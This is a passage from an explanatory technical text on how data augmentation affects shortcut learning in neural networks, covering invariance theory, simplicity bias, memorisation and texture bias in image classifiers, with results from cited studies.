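for every pair of backgrounds $z$ and $z'$. The cow model satisfies this once the background's weight is zero.

Veitch and colleagues then ask how such a model performs when the hidden common cause or the way people selected the data changes, but the causal relations and label proportions stay fixed. If the label causes the features, as an animal causes its outline in a photograph, the invariant model with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant model in the new conditions.

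It performs best of all models in the worst case under two further assumptions: the background carries no information about the animal beyond the accidental association, and every background occurs with more than one label. The cow example satisfies both, but it would fail the second if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand.

The guarantee is weaker when the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. It then holds only if the association is purely accidental and comes from either selection or a common cause. If the association comes from a common cause, the effect of that cause must also simply add to the effect of the text.

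An invariant model's answers can still be correlated with the background. In the cow example, a model that uses only the outline answers "cow" for 86% of the pictures on grass and 14% of those on sand, because most animals on grass are cows. To make the two percentages equal, the model would have to ignore real differences between the animals. For this kind of task, the model should answer "cow" equally often on grass and on sand when the animal is a cow, and likewise when it is a camel.

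Veitch and colleagues used Amazon reviews to test penalties based on both kinds of comparison, without training on edited examples. In a task where the label causes the text, the penalty that did not account for the label made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, while the one that did made it less sensitive. Training on edited pairs avoids relying on such penalties, but they note that suitable pairs are often hard to obtain for text.

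von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a related result for training without labels. An encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, learns to give similar numbers to two versions of one picture while keeping different pictures apart. They call whatever the edits never change "content" and whatever the edits can change "style". Under their assumptions, the encoder ends up with all the information about content and none about style beyond what content itself reveals.

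Those assumptions are strict. Augmentation must never change the content and must have some chance of changing every aspect of style. The underlying features must vary continuously, and a smooth, reversible process must turn them into pictures. The theorem also requires unlimited data and training that finds the best possible solution.

An experiment with computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object shows why the choice of edits matters. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could identify the object from the encoder's output, with 1 as a perfect score. The score was 0.42 with colour distortion alone, 0.14 with tight cropping alone, which is no better than guessing, and 1.00 with both. With colour distortion alone, the encoder could match two versions of a picture by the object's position, and with cropping alone it could match them by colour. Combining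 the edits varied both position and colour, so the encoder could no longer rely on either.

### The number and novelty of variants

More pictures from the same source would not help the cow model. In a million pictures instead of a thousand, only the outline would be right in 45,000 and only the background in 95,000. The estimated weights would settle more precisely on 2.20 and 2.94, so the background would still have the larger weight. Adding 125 new photographs with evenly mixed backgrounds to the original 1,000 would make the two weights equal. Augmentation is an easier substitute for collecting those photographs.

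The number of variants matters because random backgrounds can still correlate with the labels by chance. If engineers give each of 100 pictures one random background, the share of backgrounds that match the label will typically be within about 5 points of 50%, and 60% would not be unusual. A model could learn that chance association. With ten independent draws per picture, the typical deviation falls to about 1.6 points, which is one reason to draw new backgrounds throughout training.

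Shuffling grass and sand among the pictures breaks the correlation, but the model still has no examples with snow. In another experiment, Ilse and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits at three of the angles 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and tested them on the unseen fourth. Ordinary training gave 93.4% accuracy at 30° and 94.5% at 60°, which lie between training angles, but only 75.4% at 0° and 79.6% at 90°, which lie outside them. Adding random rotation through the full circle raised accuracy to about 96% at every angle. As with varied practice in people, though, some of that gain may come simply from training on examples similar to the test images.

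Variety can also weaken a shortcut without breaking its correlation with the label. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) put black handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. Each digit had its own set of $N$ backgrounds, so the background always identified the digit in training, whatever the value of $N$. The thesis mainly studies combining several networks, but it also reports results for single networks.

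In one test, Hidayat shuffled the familiar backgrounds so that they were paired with the wrong digits. A small network scored 37.5% when trained with four backgrounds per digit, 71.3% with eight and over 91% with 32 or more. The log-odds of the shortcut cannot explain this improvement, because background and digit were perfectly correlated in every training set. Hidayat's explanation is that more backgrounds are harder to learn, which makes the digit's shape relatively easier to use.

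Another test used backgrounds the network had never seen. With four backgrounds per digit in training, the network scored 45.7% on this test, compared with 37.5% on shuffled backgrounds. A familiar background behind the wrong digit points to a particular wrong answer, which a new background doesn't necessarily do. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because new backgrounds may also be hard for other reasons.

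These thresholds come from one artificial dataset and apply only to that training set-up. With eight backgrounds per digit, two larger networks scored 13.0% and 26.6% on the shuffled test, perhaps because they could memorise more backgrounds. The small network scored 33.1 points lower when Hidayat trained it with cross-entropy instead of squared error. The number of variants needed to discourage a shortcut therefore depends on the network and its training as well as the data.

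## How augmentation changes what gradient descent learns

In the log-odds example, the model relied on the background because the background predicted the label more often than the outline did. The stars and moons example needs a different explanation, because shape and position both gave the right answer every time. When several rules fit the training data equally well, the training process determines which one the network learns.

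### Two features that always agree

Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Every cow is (1, 3) and every camel is (−1, −3), so either number alone identifies the animal, but the shortcut is three times as strong. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Any pair of positive weights classifies every training picture correctly.

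Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a linear model, each cow moves the weights in the direction of its own two numbers, and each camel moves them in the opposite direction to its own. Here both animals move the weights towards (1, 3), so weights that start at zero keep the ratio 1 to 3 throughout training. Weights in this ratio also give the maximum-margin rule, which leaves the largest possible distance between the nearest training examples and the boundary where the answer changes. If the shortcut flips, a cow becomes (1, −3). With weights (1, 3), its total is 1 − 9 = −8, so the model classifies it as a camel.

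Augmentation adds a flipped copy of every picture with the same label. The cows (1, 3) and (1, −3) have equal and opposite effects on the shortcut's weight, so that weight stays at zero. The maximum-margin rule then puts all its weight on the core feature, and a flipped cow gets a total of 1. The distance to the boundary falls from about 3.2 to 1 because the wider margin depended on the shortcut.

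In principle, a single flipped picture can change the maximum-margin rule in this way, though a single mislabelled one could instead put all the weight on the shortcut. But gradient descent can take a long time to reach that rule. If a share $\alpha$ of the pictures keeps the original alignment, the first step from zero is proportional to $(1,\,3(2\alpha-1))$. A flipped cow then gets a total proportional to $1-9(2\alpha-1)$, which is negative whenever $\alpha$ is above 5/9. After this step, the model therefore classifies flipped pictures correctly only if they make up more than four ninths of the training set.

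Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for neural networks. They write $\beta^s$ for the strength of the shortcut and $\beta^c$ for the strength of the core feature. The network learns the shortcut faster early in training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c.$$

In the two-number example, these strengths correspond to the squares 9 and 1. When the condition holds, the expected loss on pictures with a misleading shortcut at first rises above 0.69, the loss from giving both classes equal probability, while the loss on the other pictures falls below it. If an edit randomises every background, $\alpha$ becomes 0.5 and the left side becomes zero, so the condition can't hold.

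The proof covers only the start of training and uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a ResNet50 as it trained on Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they recorded its average output for landbirds on land, using the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird.

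### Simplicity bias

The shortcut in the two-number example has an advantage because it is stronger. Networks can also learn one feature before another because it is simpler, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes. If all high values mean "cow" and all low values mean "camel", one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

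Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To see which features the networks used, they shuffled either the simple feature or the complex ones among the examples. Even with 249 complex features, shuffling the simple one reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones at once had no effect. The same kind of network could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple feature from the data.

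In a more realistic dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, used only the digit. They could have classified the images nearly as well from the photograph alone, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the cars and trucks without the digits.

A network can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. In another artificial dataset, the simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%. Small networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, even when Shah and colleagues varied several training settings to improve the result. The log-odds example doesn't explain this, because a model that weighted features by their reliability would have used the complex ones.

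The maximum-margin example can't fully explain the preference for simple features either. Shah and colleagues cite proofs that linear networks converge to the maximum-margin rule when a linear boundary can separate the classes. That rule uses every helpful feature to some extent, but their networks ignored the complex ones and ended up with a much smaller margin than they could have had. Shah and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature and one three-band feature. The weight on the simple feature ends up larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, whereas a large-margin network would weight the two equally. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias more generally for this type of network.

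Shah and colleagues only conjecture that real shortcuts are usually simple, and the artificial features they tested are far more clear-cut than grass or fur. If that conjecture is right, randomising a shortcut should have much the same effect as removing it did in their experiments. But the change probably has to be large enough to make the simple feature useless. Adversarial training, which uses inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, did not make their networks use the complex features.

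### Rare features and memorised noise

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) follows gradient descent step by step to explain why a network neglects a useful feature and how augmentation can change this. The paper uses a "multi-view" model of data, in which examples of one class can show different core features. For instance, a cow facing right and a cow facing left are different when a network compares their pixels.

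Each picture in the model is a set of patches. One patch contains a core feature of type $k$, which occurs in a share $\rho_k$ of the pictures. Another contains strong random noise that is different in every picture. A network can therefore fit a training picture either by learning its core feature or by memorising its noise, but memorised noise is useless on new pictures.

The outcome depends on which happens first. Let $g$ measure how closely one of the network's filters matches core feature $k$, and let $h$ measure how closely it matches the noise in one particular picture. Near the start of training, and leaving out small terms,

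$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \frac{\rho_k}{2}\,g^{\,q-1}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\,h^{\,q-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of training pictures, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $q\ge 3$ is a constant that comes from the network's design. Both matches accelerate as they grow. The core feature benefits from every picture that contains it, so its growth depends on $\rho_k$. The noise in a single picture has only that picture behind it, hence the division by $n$, but it grows faster if it is strong and also starts $\sigma$ times higher. Solving the two equations gives learning times proportional to $1/\rho_k$ for the core feature and $n/\sigma^q$ for the noise. The network therefore memorises first whenever $\rho_k$ is well below $\sigma^q/n$.

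Suppose 95% of 1,000 pictures have the right-facing feature and 5% have the left-facing one, with $\sigma=5$ and $q=3$. Adding a mirrored copy of every picture doubles the dataset, and each feature then appears in 50% of the pictures. The table shows the learning times in arbitrary units, without the constants that the theory doesn't specify.

| What the network learns | Original pictures | With mirrored copies |
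|---|---|---|
| Right-facing feature | 1.1 | 2 |
| Left-facing feature | 20 | 2 |
| Noise in a single picture | 8 | 16 |

Without the copies, the network memorises the left-facing pictures at time 8, before it would have learned their core feature at time 20. Once it classifies every training picture correctly, the gradients become small, so it learns little more. Mirroring makes the rare feature ten times as common and halves the influence of each picture's noise, so the network learns both core features before it memorises anything.

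Shen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained without augmentation fits the training set perfectly but misclassifies about half of the new pictures that have a rare feature, while the same network trained with augmentation has an error close to zero. The theorems assume very high-dimensional data and edits that turn each core feature exactly into the others. They describe the network when it first fits all the training pictures with a reasonable margin, so they don't rule out that it would learn the rare features later. Shen and colleagues also show that a non-linear network can memorise at noise levels where a linear model would still learn the features, which makes augmentation useful in more situations.

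The theorems are about overfitting to memorised noise. For shortcuts, Shen and colleagues only sketch a proof. If a pattern such as grass appears in a larger share of one class than of the other, the network's match with it initially grows at a rate that depends on the difference between the two shares. An edit that made grass equally common in both classes would remove this initial growth, as flipping did in the two-number example.

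They tested the idea on shortcuts using photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They added a row of random pixels to some of the training pictures, always in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test pictures had no such row. In one version of the training, they randomly moved the row up or down by as much as two pixels in every epoch and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

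When the row was well away from the middle, its position still identified the animal after these shifts. Test accuracy improved anyway. Shen and colleagues conclude that the shifts made the shortcut harder to learn, so the network relied on it less. Hidayat explained the benefit of more varied backgrounds similarly.

If slow-learned features are the bottleneck, augmenting only the examples that contain them should help. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* They took the 30–40% of training examples that a network had not learned early on and used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make new versions that kept the features but changed the noise. This raised accuracy by up to 2.8% and worked better than augmenting the whole dataset. Repeating the slow examples unchanged more than once made accuracy worse, which fits the theory, because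 exact copies strengthen the noise along with the feature.

### Removing some of the evidence

Many common augmentations hide part of a picture. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyse the effect of this in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*. In their model, every class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aeroplane, and either is enough to identify the class. Most pictures show both features clearly, but a small share show only one.

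Their main assumption is that, with some fixed probability, the edit weakens one of the two features. A feature's strength in the original picture is at least 1, and the edit can reduce it to a constant below 0.4. If a picture shows both features, the weakened one is chosen at random and the other keeps its full strength. Random cropping might weaken a feature by cutting off the aeroplane's tail.

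Under this assumption and some technical ones, Li and colleagues prove that a three-layer network trained with such edits learns both features of every class. Without the edits, the network learns one feature of each class, determined by its random starting weights, and almost nothing of the other. Both networks correctly classify new pictures that show both features. On pictures that show only one, the network trained with edits is still right almost every time, but the one trained without them is wrong about half the time, because the feature it learned is often the missing one. The edits help because a network that has learned only the nose still has a high loss on a picture with the nose cropped out, and it can reduce that loss only by learning the tail.

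They also study Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels. In their analysis, blending makes the network learn its existing features more strongly, which improves accuracy on noisy pictures. It doesn't make the network learn the missing feature, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stays the same.

On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a DenseNet-121 network reached 73.75% accuracy without augmentation, 77.83% with random cropping and 79.59% with both cropping and Mixup. The ranking fits the theory, but these are in-distribution tests, and accuracy alone can't show whether the networks learned more features per class. Mixup alone raised accuracy to 75.55%, which the theorem for ordinary pictures doesn't predict.

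The theorem doesn't show that augmentation removes a shortcut, because both of its features are genuine. If one were a shortcut, the result would suggest that the network learns it along with the core feature. In the two-number example, if the edits sometimes blank out the shortcut and sometimes the core feature, the training set also contains cows at (1, 0) and (0, 3). The maximum-margin weights are then in the ratio 3 to 1, and a flipped cow gets a total of 3 − 3 = 0, which puts it on the boundary. If the edits blank out only the shortcut, all the weight goes to the core feature.

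### Noise as a smoothness penalty

An older explanation makes no reference to features. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding random noise to the inputs has the same effect as adding a penalty to the training loss. For squared error and small noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the penalised loss on one example is approximately

$$\big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2.$$

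The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, so the penalty favours smooth functions. A direct expansion also produces a term with second derivatives, but Bishop showed that a penalty with only first derivatives is enough for training.

Noise can reduce overfitting because a function that passes exactly through every noisy training point often has to change steeply between them, which the penalty discourages. But this doesn't explain why the network would stop using a shortcut. For a linear model, the penalty is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. In the two-number example, equal noise on both features makes the weights smaller but leaves them in the ratio 1 to 3, so the model still classifies a flipped cow as a camel.

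Unequal noise can change the answer. If the noise has variance $\sigma_c^2$ on the core feature and $\sigma_s^2$ on the shortcut, squared-error training gives weights in the ratio

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} : \frac{3}{\sigma_s^2}.$$

The model then classifies a flipped cow correctly only if $\sigma_s^2$ is more than nine times $\sigma_c^2$. Someone has to choose to add the extra noise to the shortcut, and the theory of smoothness is no use in making that choice. Bishop's approximation also applies only to small changes, and replacing a pasture with a beach is a large change.

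*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) extends this idea from noise to augmentation in general, which it treats as implicit spectral regularisation. This kind of regularisation penalises some directions of variation in the data more than others, as unequal noise does here.

### Augmentation as extra data

Another common view is that an augmented example is an easily made substitute for a new one. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) measures this with exchange rates, the number of real examples that would improve accuracy as much as a given augmentation. In one test, the researchers trained a network on 48,000 CIFAR-100 images with augmentation and compared it with networks trained on up to 50,000 images without it. Where the augmented network did better than all the others, they extended the others' trend using a power law, a curve on which each further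 gain in accuracy takes many more examples than the last.

For some augmentations of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, accuracy was higher than the curve fitted to results without augmentation would ever reach, so by that estimate no amount of extra real data could match it. The estimate depends on extending the curve far beyond the data, but if it is even roughly right, augmentation must do something besides enlarge the dataset.

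Shen and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 training set at 50,000 pictures and varied how many were edited copies rather than originals. When at least half were originals, an edited copy raised test accuracy almost as much as a new picture. Each original then had at most one copy, so the network had little chance to learn a general invariance from the copies. Shen and colleagues think the copies helped by showing an important feature, such as a cat's ear, in a slightly different place.

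More real data can be harmful if it is the wrong kind. In an artificial task, Shen and colleagues placed a core feature at one of 15 positions and trained a small network on roughly equal numbers of examples for each. They then added more correctly labelled examples with the feature at the third position. Unless the noise was very strong, accuracy on a balanced test stayed the same or fell. Exchange rates treat all real examples from the usual source alike, so they can't capture this difference. For the same reason, they are of little use for studying shortcuts, which more data from the same source leaves intact.

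### When the core feature is hard to extract

A network that stops using a shortcut still has to find the core feature. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, suspected that augmentation might achieve the first without the second. They tested this with sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The core feature, which determined the correct answer, was one of four patterns:

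- the number 1 appears somewhere;
- the sequence begins with the same number twice;
- the first and last numbers are the same;
- two neighbouring numbers are the same.

The first pattern scored about 280 bits on their measure of how hard a feature is for the network to extract, and the last scored about 250,000 bits.

The researchers began with 200,000 sequences. Half contained both the core feature and the shortcut (answer "yes"), and half contained neither (answer "no"). They then added up to 100,000 sequences with only the shortcut (answer "no") and up to 100,000 with only the core feature (answer "yes"). They trained 1,191 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on different mixtures of these sequences.

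When the core feature was the number 1, networks learned to use it even when the training data had only one sequence with the shortcut alone for every 10,000 with both features. They did much worse when the core feature was neighbouring duplicates. Even with equal numbers of these two kinds of sequence, the networks typically stopped relying on the shortcut, the number 2, but did not learn to use the duplicates properly unless the data also included a very large number of sequences with the duplicates alone.

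Small amounts of augmentation often improved some answers at the expense of others. As Jha and colleagues added the first 2,000 or so sequences with only the core feature, about 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on sequences that contained that feature but stayed flat or fell on those without it. This would happen if a network began to answer "yes" more often when there was no 2, without detecting the core feature. With larger amounts, accuracy rose on every kind of sequence. A test with only the kind of example that was added would have shown steady improvement from the start.

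The two kinds of added example also had different effects. Across all the experiments, adding shortcut-only sequences improved accuracy on other shortcut-only sequences but had no significant effect on sequences with only the core feature. For neighbouring duplicates, if the training data included ten or fewer core-only sequences, no number of shortcut-only sequences helped the network recognise the core feature without the 2. When core-only sequences made up around 1% of the data, adding shortcut-only sequences could reduce accuracy. Jha and colleagues suggest that the networks may then have relied on other patterns, such as particular pairs of numbers, that worked in training but not in the test.

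These were small networks trained from scratch on an artificial task with a single shortcut, and Jha and colleagues caution that large pretrained language models may behave differently. In their task, an editor could easily produce both kinds of example by inserting or replacing a 2. With real text, one kind may be harder to produce than the other. In natural language inference, for example, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and a common shortcut is to answer "yes" if the two share many words. Templates can produce any number of pairs that share words but where one sentence doesn't follow from the other, while people probably have to write the pairs where it follows without shared words.

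## General-purpose image transformations and the evidence for them

Engineers who train image models usually apply the same few transformations whatever the task, often without knowing which shortcuts their data contain. Each transformation disturbs only some cues, so it can weaken only the shortcuts that rely on those cues.

### The standard transformations

A random crop cuts a rectangular piece out of a picture and resizes it to fit the network. In the usual recipe for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the piece can cover from 8% to 100% of the original. A horizontal flip mirrors the picture, and a colour change alters its hue, brightness or contrast. The label stays the same in all three cases, which can make it wrong for a small crop. A crop from a photograph labelled "cow", for example, might show only grass.

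Mixup takes two pictures, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends them pixel by pixel. It blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7, the first picture shows a cow and the second a camel. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the first and 100 in the second becomes $0.7\times200 + 0.3\times100 = 170$, and the new label is 70% cow and 30% camel. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has a cross-entropy loss of 0.61. If it gives "cow" 90%, the loss rises to 0.76, so mixup discourages overconfidence. It does nothing to discourage use of the background. The blend contains grass at 70% strength and sand at 30%, and a model that responds only to the landscape can still get the proportions right.

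CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and splits the label between the two in proportion to their areas. A 112 by 112 pixel patch covers a quarter of a 224 by 224 picture, so a cow picture with a patch that size from a camel picture is labelled 75% cow and 25% camel. If the patch shows only sky, the label is partly wrong because no part of the camel is in the picture.

RandAugment picks operations at random from a list of about 14, such as rotation, shearing and changes of contrast, and applies them to the picture one after another. Engineers choose only how many operations to apply and how strong to make them. AugMix sends a picture through several short random chains of these operations, averages the results and blends that average with the original. It keeps the original label and adds a consistency loss, which penalises the model for making different predictions for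 the original and the mixtures.

| Transformation | Cues it disturbs | Cues it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop | Size, position and overall outline of the object | Colour and texture |
| Horizontal flip | Left–right orientation | Colour, texture and background |
| Colour change | Hue, brightness and contrast | Outline, and the pattern of fur or grass |
| Mixup | Clarity of every cue | The link between each cue and the label |
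| CutMix | The complete outline, and any part that the patch covers | Texture and background within each piece |
| RandAugment | Mainly geometry and colour, depending on the draw | What the background shows |
| AugMix | Colour, fine detail and exact edges | What the background shows |

None of these transformations moves the cow off the grass, which takes a separate edit that replaces the background.

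### Repainting photographs to remove texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment on augmentation and shortcuts in images. The researchers tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard image networks of the time, recognise objects by shape or by texture, meaning a surface pattern such as fur or skin. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly when shown separately.

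Ten people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the elephant-skinned cat a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

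Skin texture is part of an elephant, unlike the grass behind a cow, but relying on it still counts as a shortcut if the model has to work where texture is missing or damaged, as in a drawing or a photograph taken in snow. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings of the same objects, although Geirhos and colleagues caution that these pictures also look unlike anything in the training data.

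They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434, and kept the label. In this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the class, but most of the shape remains. They had made the cue-conflict test pictures with a different style-transfer method, so a network could not do well on the test merely by learning the quirks of one method. After training on the repainted pictures alone, a ResNet-50 classified images by shape in 81% of its decisions, up from 22%.

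To check that local texture was no longer enough to classify the repainted pictures, they also trained BagNets, modified networks that use only small patches of a picture. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10.0% of repainted pictures when trained and tested on those instead. An unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0% on the same two tasks.

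The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs, while the one trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on repainted ones. The next table gives the stricter top-one accuracy, which counts only the first answer, and a score for locating objects in a different collection, Pascal VOC.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection score |
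|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then further training on originals | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 16 points when all the training images were repainted, and by 1.5 points when half were. A drop is expected for the reason given in the cow and camel example, since texture helps to classify ordinary photographs. The last network in the table was 0.6 points more accurate than the first, but it had also trained for longer, which could account for the difference.

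Geirhos and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of test pictures with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Training on both original and repainted pictures lowered the error score from 76.7 to 69.3 and strongly improved results on 13 of the 15 kinds, although the training pictures contained none of them. In a separate test, the network trained only on repainted pictures performed better than the original network on almost every distortion except blurring. They suggest this is because paintings have many sharp edges, which the network may have come to rely on.

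### Crops that increase reliance on texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether standard image transformations have a similar effect to repainting a million photographs. They began with random cropping, which Geirhos and colleagues had used routinely, because they suspected that it increased texture bias. A crop of a large central object often removes part of the outline but leaves plenty of texture, so shape becomes the less reliable cue.

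By comparison, all four networks chose shape more often but had lower ordinary accuracy after training with centre crops, which always take the same middle part of the picture.

| Network | Shape choices, random crops | Shape choices, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
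| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

In the cow example, random cropping makes the outline less than 90% reliable and does not change the competing cue. An engineer who evaluated the transformation with an in-distribution test would see a gain of 3 to 9 points but would not see that the model's strategy had changed.

Other transformations had the opposite effect. Hermann and colleagues applied colour distortion, blur and noise, each to a random half of the pictures, and then added further changes one at a time. Each row below includes all the changes above it. They tested the networks on ImageNet and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes.

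| Training of a ResNet-50 | Shape choices | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Add colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Add blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Apply the edits to 75% of pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
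| Train three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Ordinary edits can therefore make a network favour shape without repainting the images. But a stronger preference for shape did not always come with higher accuracy on sketches. Colour distortion alone added 5.7 of the roughly 8 points gained on sketches, without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. The last two steps raised the shape score by another 13.5 points, but accuracy on sketches stayed about the same and accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.4 points.

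Another weakness of the shape score is that it can rise because a network gets worse at recognising texture. Sobel filtering, which keeps little more than a picture's edges, raised a ResNet-50's score from 19.5% to 24.8%. The share of test pictures in which the network identified the shape correctly rose only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%, while the share for texture fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. The final network in the table did get better at identifying shapes, but it was still right in only 38.3% of cases.

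### Why networks prefer texture

In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, offers one explanation for why AI relies on texture. He says that far more pixels carry texture information than lie on an object's boundary, and that a network's first steps detect local features.

Hermann and colleagues found that texture was no easier to learn than shape when they trained networks on Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data to learn the large one. The researchers conclude that networks' preference for texture comes mainly from the training pictures. ImageNet, for example, has many breeds of dog with similar outlines, and a network needs the fur to tell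 them apart.

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper by a researcher at the company BrainChip, argues instead that the preference for texture is rooted in the architecture of convolutional networks and that neither more data nor augmentation will remove it. As a claim about which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, this is hard to reconcile with the repainting experiment, in which the same architecture went from 22% to 81% shape choices. Hermann and colleagues also found that architecture had much less influence than augmentation, and that replacing convolution with self-attention, which compares distant parts of a picture directly, made no substantial difference.

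Kayyam's claim is more plausible for global shape, the way all the parts of an object fit together. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concludes that such networks use short stretches of contour and the relations between them, but are not very sensitive to the whole shape. A network could choose "cat" in a cue-conflict test by recognising just an ear. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* criticises shape-versus-texture scores because they measure shape only relative to texture, which hides how good a model is at either. It proposes testing models on pairs of pictures that arrange the same local pieces into two different objects, and giving credit only when a model recognises both.

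Newer networks can slightly favour shape over texture and still recognise shape much less reliably than people do. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports on five top-performing networks. On cue-conflict pictures that showed the object's outer contour without any shading, they named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People asked to name the shape were right 87% of the time. The networks received no such instruction, but that can't account for the gap, because their correct answers for shape and texture combined came to only 61%.

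In a much larger comparison, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, including silhouettes and patches of fur without an outline. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, people did better than the networks whenever the silhouette was the only clue. In a follow-up, the researchers filled outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People still recognised the objects easily, but most networks failed, and some labelled a cat or a butterfly as a crossword puzzle or chain mail.

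The press reports also describe silhouette recognition as an often insurmountable hurdle for AI, which goes beyond these results. EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para* quotes He as saying that no model fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition, but a network can fall short of that and still recognise many silhouettes. Models trained on pictures with text came considerably closer to people overall, though they lost this advantage when the test disrupted or isolated the global shape. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that the best recent models it tested, including one trained on pictures and text, matched or exceeded human accuracy. A model can have good overall accuracy while making weak use of global shape, since most pictures offer other cues.

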